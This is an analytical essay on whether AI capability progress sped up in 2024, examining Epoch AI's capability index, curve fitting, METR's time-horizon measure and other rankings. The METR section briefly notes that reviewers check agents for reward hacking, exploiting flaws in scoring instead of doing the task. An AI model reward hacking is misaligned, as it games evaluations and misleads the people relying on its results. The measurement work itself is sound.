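Lewis compares the ECI with IQ. In a classical IQ test, psychologists rank people by their total scores, fit the ranks to a bell curve, and set the average to 100 and the standard deviation to 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition, not because anyone discovered that the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence. In the ECI, the S-curve determines which steps count as equal, as the bell curve does for IQ.

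IQ is still useful, and Lewis accepts that the ECI is too. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so it makes sense to say that one model is more capable than another. Lewis objects to using the scores to measure how much more capable it is, or how fast capability is growing. Educational testers have a similar problem when they join tests for different ages into one scale. Depending on the method, children's learning can appear to speed up or slow down with age. These testers may have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, far more than Epoch AI has benchmarks and models.

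Ho and colleagues estimate that capability may have risen about twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the earlier step impressed many people more. This mismatch gives the objection some intuitive force. Ho and colleagues suggest that frequent releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later progress less noticeable, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch needs no explanation, because the sizes of the jumps are only artifacts of the formula.

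Benchmarks also change along with the models, because researchers design new tests to separate the current best models from one another. If progress were slowing, but each new test were only slightly harder than the last and covered a narrower range of ability, scores would still move quickly and progress could look steady. The ECI formula can distinguish this case from steady progress only by assuming that every benchmark has the same S-curve, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine little more than the order of the models.

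Lewis applies this to 2024, when reasoning models arrived along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the areas where those models are strongest. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. The index may therefore have begun to give more weight to what the new models did best, so that the same general progress produced more points.

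Some outside evidence supports the spacing of Ho and colleagues' scale. A straight line from their capability estimates to the logarithm of the time horizon explains 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. If the unit of one measure had changed a lot and the other had not, the relationship should have been curved.

Lewis replies that both units may have changed at the same point. METR's tasks include one set of very short software actions and another of longer projects. A long project is like a chain of short actions, so a small improvement in reliability per step can greatly raise the chance of completing it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task 12% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it 36% of the time. Time-horizon progress appears to speed up at about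 the score where models finish the short set and move on to the long one. The agreement between the two measures would then be weaker evidence than it looks.

Lewis calls this explanation of 2024 far from conclusive. The data also fit a simpler explanation, that newer benchmarks really are steeper and the formula handles them correctly.

### How much the unit would have to change

Epoch AI responds to the general objection by saying that absolute slopes mean nothing, but relative changes in slope show faster or slower progress. This is correct if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

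Stretching the scale smoothly also preserves a sudden change of pace. The frontier has almost the same score just before and just after the change, so a point represents almost the same amount of progress on both sides, and the ratio of the two rates barely changes. The comparison becomes weaker as the two periods move further apart on the scale.

The September figures indicate roughly how much smooth drift would remove the step-up. The models before reasoning models range from about 126 to 138, and the reasoning models from about 137 to 162. For 6 points a year in the first range to represent as much real progress as 14 in the second, each point would have to be worth nearly 5% less than the one below it. A point at 162 would then be worth less than a fifth of a point at 126. Removing the step-up this way would also turn the reasoning models' straight line into a steep slowdown, with real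 progress in mid-2026 at under a third of its September 2024 pace.

Lewis's account of 2024 depends on an abrupt change in the unit, which would avoid this problem. By Epoch AI's earlier figures of 8 and 15, a point after the change would have to be worth about half as much as a point before it.

Lewis found that newer benchmarks are 1.5 times as steep as older ones. The ECI fit already allows for the steepness it detects, because its formula turns the same rise in score into fewer points on a steeper benchmark, so the finding does not mean that points have shrunk by that much. The step-up is an artefact only if the allowance is too small. It may be somewhat too small, because the September index used a penalty that pulls the estimates of steepness towards zero. When Lewis removed the penalty, the newer benchmarks came out about twice as steep as the older ones. If that figure is right and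 the rest of the fit stayed the same, then with the earlier pace held at 8 points a year, the later pace would fall by about a quarter, from 15 to about 11, and would still be the faster of the two.

This calculation is rough, and it leaves out the shift towards mathematics and programming, which no correction for steepness can remove. It suggests that the 2024 step-up is probably too large for a change of unit to fully explain. A change of unit could more easily account for a smaller speed-up. For example, a drop of less than a quarter in the value of a point would be enough to eliminate an apparent speed-up of 30%.

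### Findings that do not depend on the unit

Some conclusions depend only on the order of the scores, so they hold however the axis is stretched. These include which model leads and how many months one developer trails another in reaching the same score. In Epoch AI's September data, OpenAI first passed 142 with o1 in December 2024, and Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 about five months later. OpenAI passed 154 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, and Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.6 eight weeks later. These dates would be the same if the scale gave 142 and 154 different values.

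A reader can also compare how quickly different developers crossed the same range. OpenAI took 359 days to get from 142 to 154, Google DeepMind 325 and Anthropic 259. Those 12 points represent the same amount of real progress for all three, whatever that amount is. The shorter times do not show that the frontier sped up, since a developer that is behind can learn from the leader's methods. The frontier crosses each range only once, so comparing its pace in 2023 and 2026 always requires an assumption about how much progress a point represents in different ranges.

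These findings are still subject to measurement error. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 5 are within a point of one another in the September data, with error bars several points wide, so their order is uncertain. The crossing times are also sensitive to where the range begins. If it began at 141.5 instead of 142, Anthropic's crossing would start three months earlier, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.8, and would take 346 days, almost as long as OpenAI's.

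## Fitting the trend: the step-up of 2024

Two analyses of the ECI supply most of the evidence that progress sped up in 2024. In December 2025, Epoch AI fitted a continuous line with one bend to the frontier and placed the bend in April 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and to other models, which puts the change in September 2024. Both analyses found the later pace to be about twice the earlier one. The later pace is fairly well measured, but the earlier one is estimated from only a few models from 2021 to early 2024, so the size of the speed-up depends heavily on which of them the fit includes.

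### A line with one bend

The public index leaves out models released before 2023. For the December analysis, Epoch AI included older ones, some with only three benchmark scores, for a total of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It then took a running maximum, keeping only the models that scored higher than every earlier one. This left 17 models, from DeepMind's Gopher at 104.0 to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0.

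The formula for the fitted line is

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

where t is the release date in years and τ is the breakpoint. Before the breakpoint the last term is zero, so the line rises by b points a year. After it, the line rises by b + c points a year. The two parts always meet at τ, so the formula allows a bend but no jump. For any given τ, ordinary least squares finds the best a, b and c. Epoch AI's program tried 5,000 dates for τ and kept the one with the smallest total squared error.

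The trend fits best with a break on April 8, 2024. The frontier gained 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 per year after it, a speed-up of 1.85 times.

The exact date of the breakpoint means little, because other dates fit nearly as well. It falls one day before OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is one of the 17 data points. Moving the breakpoint to September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini, changes the slopes to 9.1 and 16.8 points a year and increases the squared error by only 15%.

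One of the 17 points also has a doubtful date. The December data list one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024, with a score of 132.3. In the September 2026 data, Epoch AI lists two versions, one from May 2024 with a score of 127.2 and one from September 2024 with a score of 132.7, so the December entry seems to combine the later version's score with the earlier version's date. Without that entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have set the record in June 2024, and substituting it moves the best breakpoint at most five weeks later.

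### Testing whether the bend is real

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has more parameters to adjust. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) correct for this by adding a penalty for each parameter:

AIC = n ln(RSS / n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS / n) + k ln(n)

Here n is the number of points, k is the number of parameters and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. Lower values are better. With 17 points, each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and 2.8 to the BIC, so adding a bend lowers either score only if it reduces the errors substantially.

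Epoch AI published the values of both criteria for the straight line and the bent line. The middle column comes from fitting a quadratic, a curve whose slope rises steadily, to the same 17 points.

| | Straight line | Quadratic curve | Line with one bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Typical error, ECI points | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| AIC | 48.8 | 46.1 | 43.6 |
| BIC | 50.4 | 48.6 | 47.0 |

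The bent line scores better on both AIC and BIC. Halving the difference in AIC and raising e to that power gives an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1 in favor of the bend. The same calculation with BIC gives an approximate Bayes factor, which Epoch AI puts at 5.7. This is the number by which the data should multiply a reader's prior odds, so a reader who began by thinking the two shapes equally likely should give the bend about 85%. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post about a similar fit to METR's time horizons, suggested starting from odds such as 4 to 1 in favor of the straight line. With those starting odds, Epoch AI's figure would give the bend only about 59%.

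Both criteria probably favor the bent line too much. They penalize the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, but a search over 5,000 dates has many chances to find one that fits the noise. They also treat the 17 errors as independent, although a model that scores unusually high keeps others from setting a record for months.

The advantage over the quadratic is smaller, between about 2 to 1 and 3.5 to 1. So the 17 points favor some kind of speed-up over none, but they are only weak evidence for a sudden change in 2024 rather than a gradual one over the whole period. The forum post *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations* also compared these shapes by AIC, using METR's time horizons, and the broken lines again did better than the smooth curve.

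Epoch AI checked its result with a bootstrap, refitting the line to thousands of resampled datasets. The bent line had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples and the lower BIC in about 80%. The 90% ranges were 6 to 11 points a year for the early slope, 13 to 18 for the later slope, and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. The breakpoint could fall anywhere in a 17-month range, from March 17, 2023, three days after the release of GPT-4, to August 19, 2024, three weeks before the release of o1-mini.

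### A jump and a new slope

In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI assumed that reasoning models caused the step-up and did not search for the date it began. It split the models into non-reasoning and reasoning groups and fitted a straight line to the record-setters in each. It classed every model released up to GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It classed every later model as reasoning. The line for the ten non-reasoning record-setters rises 6.4 points a year, and the line for the 13 reasoning ones rises 14.2. Epoch AI rounds these to 6 and 14.

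These lines don't have to meet. On September 12, 2024, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at 132.6. This 4.7-point jump is equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier pace. The gap then widens to more than 8 points by late February 2025.

A continuous line cannot jump, so it has to start climbing before the jump. The reasoning line rises 7.8 points a year faster than the other September line, and if both are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, about 220 days before o1-mini. A bent line that followed both trends exactly would have its breakpoint there, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model. The April date in the December analysis is therefore compatible with a change that happened in September.

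This also helps explain why the later slope is 15.5 in one analysis and 14.2 in the other, because the bent line's slope has to include the jump. The September analysis also covers six more months of models and uses a revised version of the index.

The difference matters for forecasts. If all the extra progress had come from a jump, the frontier would be rising by 6 points a year again by now.

### How the starting point changes the early pace

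Gopher counts as a frontier model in the December data only because it comes first in the series, and the first model sets a record by default. Two more models, Google's GLaM and Microsoft and NVIDIA's Megatron-Turing NLG, raised the record over the next seven weeks, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then raised it by almost 9 points in March 2022. This burst of apparent progress makes the early line steeper. The 90% intervals for the three models before GPT-3.5 are each at least 27 points wide, and Epoch AI's notice of the results advised caution with all scores from before 2023.

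The table shows how the bent line changes when the series starts at a different point or excludes GPT-4. All the fits use the December scores and keep the breakpoint at April 8, 2024.

| Points used | Before, points a year | After, points a year | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, as published | 8.3 | 15.5 | 1.9 times |
| All except GPT-4 | 8.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 times |
| From GPT-3.5 (March 2022) | 4.5 | 16.0 | 3.6 times |
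| From LLaMA-65B (February 2023) | 10.6 | 16.0 | 1.5 times |
| From GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2.7 | 16.2 | 6.1 times |

The later slope hardly changes with the starting date, but the early one ranges from 2.7 to 10.6. The highest and lowest values come from starting dates only 18 days apart. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 109.0, almost 10 points below GPT-3.5 from the year before, but a series that begins in January 2023 would count it as the frontier. GPT-4 then scored 125.8, so the early slope would include a jump of about 17 points.

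Epoch AI writes that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. In these refits, excluding them leaves the direction of the change the same but substantially alters its size. The bootstrap range of 1.3 to 3.1 times does not include this uncertainty, because the bootstrap varies which models are in the sample but keeps the starting date fixed.

GPT-3.5 is probably the most sensible of the four starting points. It was well ahead of the other models of its time in the data, and Epoch AI extended the index back to it for the April 2026 report. Starting the fit there makes the speed-up larger than the published figure, but it also means that only three models determine most of the early slope, and GPT-3.5's interval is 18 points wide.

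### The flat year after GPT-4

In the September data, the frontier rose about a third of a point in 50 weeks, from GPT-4's 126.19 in March 2023 to 126.51 for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. GPT-4 led for much longer than any later model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months, and the median lead is about seven weeks.

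Leaving GPT-4 out of the December fit does not change the early slope, as the table shows, because the models from 2021 and 2022 still constrain the start of the line. GPT-4 lies about 5 points above that line, so the fit improves without it, and the bent line's AIC advantage grows from 5.2 to 7.5.

The September analysis includes no models earlier than GPT-4, so GPT-4 strongly affects the slope for non-reasoning models. The other nine non-reasoning record-setters all came out between February 2024 and February 2025. Excluding GPT-4 raises the slope from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year and reduces the reasoning models' pace from 2.2 to 1.3 times that of the non-reasoning models. The jump is almost unchanged, at 4.9 points.

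Uncertainty about GPT-4's score has a smaller but still considerable effect. If the other nine scores stay the same, the early slope rises to 8.8 when GPT-4 is at the bottom of its 90% interval and falls to 4.7 when it is at the top.

Removing GPT-4 removes all of 2023, so the 10.8 figure describes a different period and is not a better estimate of the earlier pace. Non-reasoning models gained about 6 points a year over the two years from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, but within 2024 they were gaining nearly 11 a year. Much of the acceleration from 6 to 14 points a year had therefore already happened among models that did not reason at length.

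The flat year may reflect one company's early lead more than the pace of the field. While GPT-4 held the record, its competitors were improving quickly from lower scores. On the December scores, Anthropic rose from 119.2 with Claude 2 to 126.6 with Claude 3 Opus in under eight months. A running maximum counts only the last fraction of a point of that gain. When one developer leads early and the others spend a year catching up, the frontier looks slow in 2023 and fast in 2024, even if most developers improved at a steady pace.

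### Counting only the record-setters

Selecting records also favors models with lucky scores. If two equally capable models come out together and noise adds 2 points to one of them, that one goes into the fit. More releases mean more chances for a lucky score, and releases became much more frequent after 2023. A larger bias in later years would add a little to the apparent acceleration.

Release frequency can distort the measured pace in a second way when a fit uses the best score available on each day. Suppose true capability rises by 10 points a year, and developers release one model a year at first, then one a month. Just before the second yearly release, the best public model is almost 10 points behind what developers could build, but once releases are monthly, the gap is never more than a point. Closing that gap adds about 9 points to the rise in public scores, which looks like faster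 progress although the underlying rate has not changed.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI checked for such effects by preparing the data in four ways: record-setting models only, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score on each day, and daily values on straight lines drawn between records. The last method prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The report's main conclusions held in all four.

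A simpler check on the December data, using only the first and last models of each period, gives a similar answer. Least squares weights every record equally, and 11 of the 17 fall after the breakpoint, while the endpoints are unaffected by how many models came in between. The frontier gained 9.9 points a year from Gopher to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, and 16.6 a year from there to Gemini 3 Pro. The second rate is 1.7 times the first, close to the published 1.85, so the number of releases does not explain the speed-up. The comparison still starts with Gopher and has the same problem with the early pace.

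### How soon a doubling would show

Ho and colleagues tested how well this kind of fit detects a change by simulating a history of AI in which capability rose steadily and then suddenly sped up, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. A typical run had 600 models over ten years and 30 benchmarks. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores too close to 0 or 100%. They then estimated capabilities from the remaining scores, fitted a bent line to the frontier, and counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

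A doubling of pace took two to three months to detect when all models sped up and the noise was moderate. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling.

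The method also raised many false alarms. In simulated histories with no acceleration, it reported acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would multiply the odds that one had occurred by only about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further investigation. The simulated histories included 60 models a year, compared with about 37 in the December data.

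When applied to real scores, their method put the breakpoint in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units a year, or from 8.4 to 16.4 ECI points, a speed-up of 1.95 times. Their alarm threshold was 2, so the largest known acceleration in the record would not have triggered it. Adding data from before 2023 lowered the estimated speed-up to 1.7 times.

Models released since December 2025 provide a better test of the 2024 step-up than any simulation. Extended to June 9, 2026, the straight line fitted to the December data reaches 156.9, and the bent line reaches 162.9. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scores 162.5 in the September data. Typical revisions between the two versions of the index are about a point, too small to explain the straight line's 5.6-point miss. This is stronger evidence for a speed-up than the AIC or the BIC, because nobody could have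 adjusted the December line to fit a model that did not yet exist. It does not help distinguish a bend from a gradual curve, because the quadratic reaches 163.4, which is also close to the model's score.

### The case for reasoning models as the cause

The clearest evidence that reasoning training raises scores comes from two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. It released DeepSeek-V3 on December 26, 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, 25 days later. In its September data, Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 and R1 at 139.7. The difference of 6.6 points is about a year of progress at the non-reasoning pace. According to estimates in Epoch AI's December data, the fine-tuning that produced R1 took less than a fifth of the computation used to pretrain the base model.

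The models that set records fit the same explanation. o1-mini came out 12 weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and beat its record score by 6.6 points. Ho and colleagues note that every model that raised the frontier in their data after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up in April 2026 are also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best.

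This accounts well for the jump, but less well for the timing of the steeper slope. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found that METR's series also turned upwards in early 2024, months before o1-preview, and that several models without long reasoning were already on the faster trend. Part of the discrepancy may come from forcing the two lines to meet. The date is also unstable. When the same analysis repeatedly dropped a fifth of the points at random, half of the estimated breakpoints fell between late February and early May 2024, but one in twenty fell at the start of 2023 or earlier.

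An unstable date cannot explain why scores rose by nearly 11 points a year across the nine non-reasoning models during 2024. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, came too early to be the cause, since OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT in January 2022. The post's author thinks a secret technique is unlikely, because one important enough to change the trend permanently would have become known. Commenters on the post suggest that developers used cleaner training data, or applied reinforcement learning to checkable tasks before any of them sold a reasoning model. One cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at software engineering for its time and kept up with o1 on such tasks.

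The last suggestion fits the scores best. On this account, long reasoning was the most visible product of a broader shift towards reinforcement learning that began earlier in 2024. Developers have published too little about their training to confirm this. The post fitted separate lines to models with and without long reasoning and concluded that reasoning was probably responsible, but added that developers might have scaled up reinforcement learning at the same time.

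### Was it a temporary gain?

If reinforcement learning caused the steeper slope, the slope might last only while developers can cheaply do more of it. A new method starts as a small share of the cost of training a model. If reinforcement learning's share is 1%, using ten times as much raises the total cost by 9%. Once its share is half, using ten times as much makes the total cost 5.5 times as high. A developer can make the first few tenfold increases within a year or two, but later ones have to wait for bigger budgets and more chips. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* made this argument to explain why progress had seemed to return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3.

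In October 2025, someone fitting the ECI trend would also have had good reason to call the step-up of 2024 a one-off. In Epoch AI's September data, the frontier rose by 17.6 points a year from o1-mini to o3, in April 2025. Over the next six months, up to GPT-5 Pro, it rose by only 6.8 points a year, almost exactly the old non-reasoning pace.

Later models reversed that slowdown. From o3 to Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, the frontier rose by an average of 13.4 points a year. That is slower than the first burst but about twice the earlier rate, and it has lasted 14 months past the point when the temporary gain was supposed to end. The objection could still prove right, because the index measures what models can do, not what they cost to train. Developers may have kept up the pace by spending much more on each step, in which case the slope would fall when their budgets stopped growing.

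## Checking the answer against other measures

A flaw in the ECI could have produced the 2024 step-up, so it helps to check whether other measures show a speed-up too. Epoch AI's April 2026 report also found one in METR's time horizon and in an index of mathematics results, but not in its WeirdML V2 index.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI built the mathematics index from answers to individual questions in MATH Level 5 (a set of difficult competition problems), FrontierMath, the mock AIME, and MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics contests. The statistical model resembles the ECI's and uses the same two anchors, except that every question has its own difficulty and slope.

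WeirdML V2 needed an extra step, because a model can get some answers right by guessing and some questions have a maximum below 100%. Epoch AI therefore used

adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate) / (maximum − guessing rate)

and set negative results to zero. On a question with a guessing rate of 20% and a maximum of 90%, a raw score of 55% becomes 50%. For METR's measure, Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

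It then fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the time in years.

| Curve | Formula | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | constant in each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a breakpoint | changes once at most |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises, but more and more slowly |
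| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date, predicted the scores of later models, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the six months after each cutoff. Fitting the noise in old data does not help a flexible curve predict later scores, so this test is harder to pass than the AIC or BIC comparison of December 2025.

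The reasoning split did best across the three measures that accelerated, regardless of how Epoch AI prepared the data. It benefited somewhat from hindsight, since nobody forecasting in mid-2024 knew that reasoning models were about to arrive and would warrant a separate trend line.

A single line predicted best on WeirdML V2. Epoch AI suggests this may be because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks with WeirdML's tight limits on submissions and tools. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, and the first cutoff was in January 2025, so the test could easily have missed a bend in the trend in 2024.

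### Why the faster curves look alike

On any one of the three measures, several of the upward-bending curves predicted about as well as the reasoning split. The invented example below shows why. Its four curves all pass through 120, 136 and 160 in years 0, 2 and 4, and the forecasts begin after year 4.

| Year | Two joined lines | Quadratic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
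| 1 | 128.0 | 127.0 | 127.2 | 127.3 |
| 2 | 136 | 136 | 136 | 136 |
| 3 | 148.0 | 147.0 | 146.8 | 146.7 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 4.5 | 166.0 | 167.3 | 167.7 | 168.0 |
| 6 | 184 | 192 | 196 | 200 |
| 8 | 208 | 232 | 250 | 280 |

Six months after the last observation, the forecasts differ by at most 2 points. The typical error of the bent line in Epoch AI's December fit was 2.9 points, so noise would hide the difference. A six-month test can therefore show that progress sped up, but not which curve it is following. After four years the forecasts differ by 72 points, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in year 12.

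Epoch AI also calculated errors at nine and twelve months, where the curves are further apart, but fewer cutoffs are followed by that many months of data. To test how robust the rankings were, it dropped one observation at a time and counted a curve among the best performers if it beat the leader in at least 5% of these trials. With 20 or fewer records, one influential model is enough for a curve to qualify. Epoch AI calls the technique approximate and says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

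### How METR measures a time horizon

Two of the three measures that sped up rely almost entirely on the same kind of data, percentage scores or answers on benchmarks. METR's measure also uses the time humans take to complete tasks, which gives its scale a unit people can understand.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires people with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that let it act on a computer, then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

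METR next fits a curve to each model's results. If p is the probability of success and t is the task length in minutes, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable models, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). A model with an α of 6 and a β of 0.75 has a 50% time horizon of 256 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 71 minutes.

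Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a long horizon doesn't mean that the model works for that long. The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is an average across tasks. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The people METR timed were also new to each project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and expects that someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

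### The series since 2023

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced part of the task collection and increased it from 170 tasks to 228. METR tested some models on both versions, and the table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

| Model | Release | Original tasks | Revised tasks | 95% interval, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
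| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the original tasks and 6.5 times on the revised ones. The change of version alone cut METR's estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, raising the measured pace by about a quarter. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

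This makes small accelerations hard to establish. In December 2025, before the revision, Epoch AI found that growth in the time horizon had sped up by roughly 40%, with a breakpoint in October 2024. That breakpoint is half a year after the ECI's, and the speedup is only moderately larger than the effect of changing the tasks. Greenblatt (2025) got a similar result in August 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Doubling times were about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, which Greenblatt described as growth perhaps 50% faster than before.

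The revised tasks strengthen the case for a speed-up. They reduced METR's doubling time for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89, compared with about 196 days for the whole period since 2019. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is roughly straight until 2024 and steeper afterwards. METR retested GPT-4 on the new tasks but no model from before 2023, so the revised series covers 2023 to 2026, with few early points.

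METR changed its tasks again for the November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a time horizon of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling about every 3.6 months. That doubling rate means about tenfold growth per year, which *METR Time Horizons* had already estimated from the January version, compared with threefold before 2024. The new figure therefore does not by itself indicate a second speed-up after the one in 2024.

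### Measuring beyond the longest tasks

A time horizon is most precise when a model fails about half of the tasks near that length. Once a model succeeds on nearly everything, its time horizon depends on a few failures among the longest tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. People had completed and timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR listed at eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

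The intervals had already become very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) gave a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes on the original tasks, and could not say whether the true figure was closer to 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end of that interval is more than three and a half doublings above the lower end, or about a year of progress at the current pace.

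Cotra's forecasts show how hard it was to interpret such a number. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March, when Opus 4.6 was apparently halfway there, she thought that forecast was much too conservative. In November, the best public model reached 27 hours on METR's new and harder tasks, not far above her January forecast.

Errors in the human completion times affect the level of METR's time horizons more than the trend. METR treats each task's length as exact, although it may come from only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the lengths and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. If all the timings were too long or too short by as much as individual people's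 times differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

METR may have assigned its more skilled people to the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. If so, they would have finished sooner than others would have, making long tasks look shorter than they are and recent growth look slower than it was.

### A changing average and a public vote

Two other widely used rankings cover much of the period, but neither is much help in dating a change of pace.

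Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of benchmark scores. The index has no equivalent of the ECI's S-curve, so it flattens as models approach the maximum score on its benchmarks. The company then changes the benchmarks. When it moved from version 3 to version 4 in January 2026, the top score fell from about 73 to about 50, although the models had not got worse. Across versions, the published top scores therefore rise until the benchmarks change, then drop and start rising again.

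Retesting old models on the latest version would remove the drops, but a version hard enough to separate the models of 2026 puts those of 2023 close to the bottom, where large differences in ability produce small differences in score. The index is useful for comparing models within one version, but it cannot show whether progress is faster in 2026 than it was in 2023.

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, uses no answer key. Visitors enter a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings using

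probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their contests. If the top rating rose by 100 points every year, each year's best model should beat the previous year's best 64% of the time.

Arena's top rating has kept rising since 2023. The site has no fixed set of questions for models to saturate, but its votes can still saturate. If two models both answer an ordinary request well, voters choose between them by tone or layout, and further gains in mathematics may have little effect on the ratings. Arena ratings could therefore rise in a straight line while progress on difficult problems speeds up. Arena has also changed how it adjusts for the length and formatting of answers, which shifts the ratings, so comparisons over long periods should use ratings that Arena has recalculated with one method.

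### Could one artefact explain the agreement?

The three measures that sped up are not fully independent. The mathematics index and the ECI both use FrontierMath and the mock AIME, and all three measures use an S-curve to relate success to capability. But if that curve created false bends, the WeirdML index would probably have one too, because Epoch AI fitted the same kind of curve there.

Lewis suggested a more specific artefact, that METR's unit changed when models moved from short tasks to long ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks and found evidence that the unit is uneven. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of task length, t, adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the formula's log₂ t term with a flexible curve fitted to the data, requiring only that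 it rise with task length.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. For AI models, 20-minute tasks were barely harder than 3-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The timing casts some doubt on the 2024 step-up. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes on the revised tasks. Nine months later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes. Most of that increase, measured in doublings, was in the flat stretch, so a modest gain in capability could have looked like a sudden jump.

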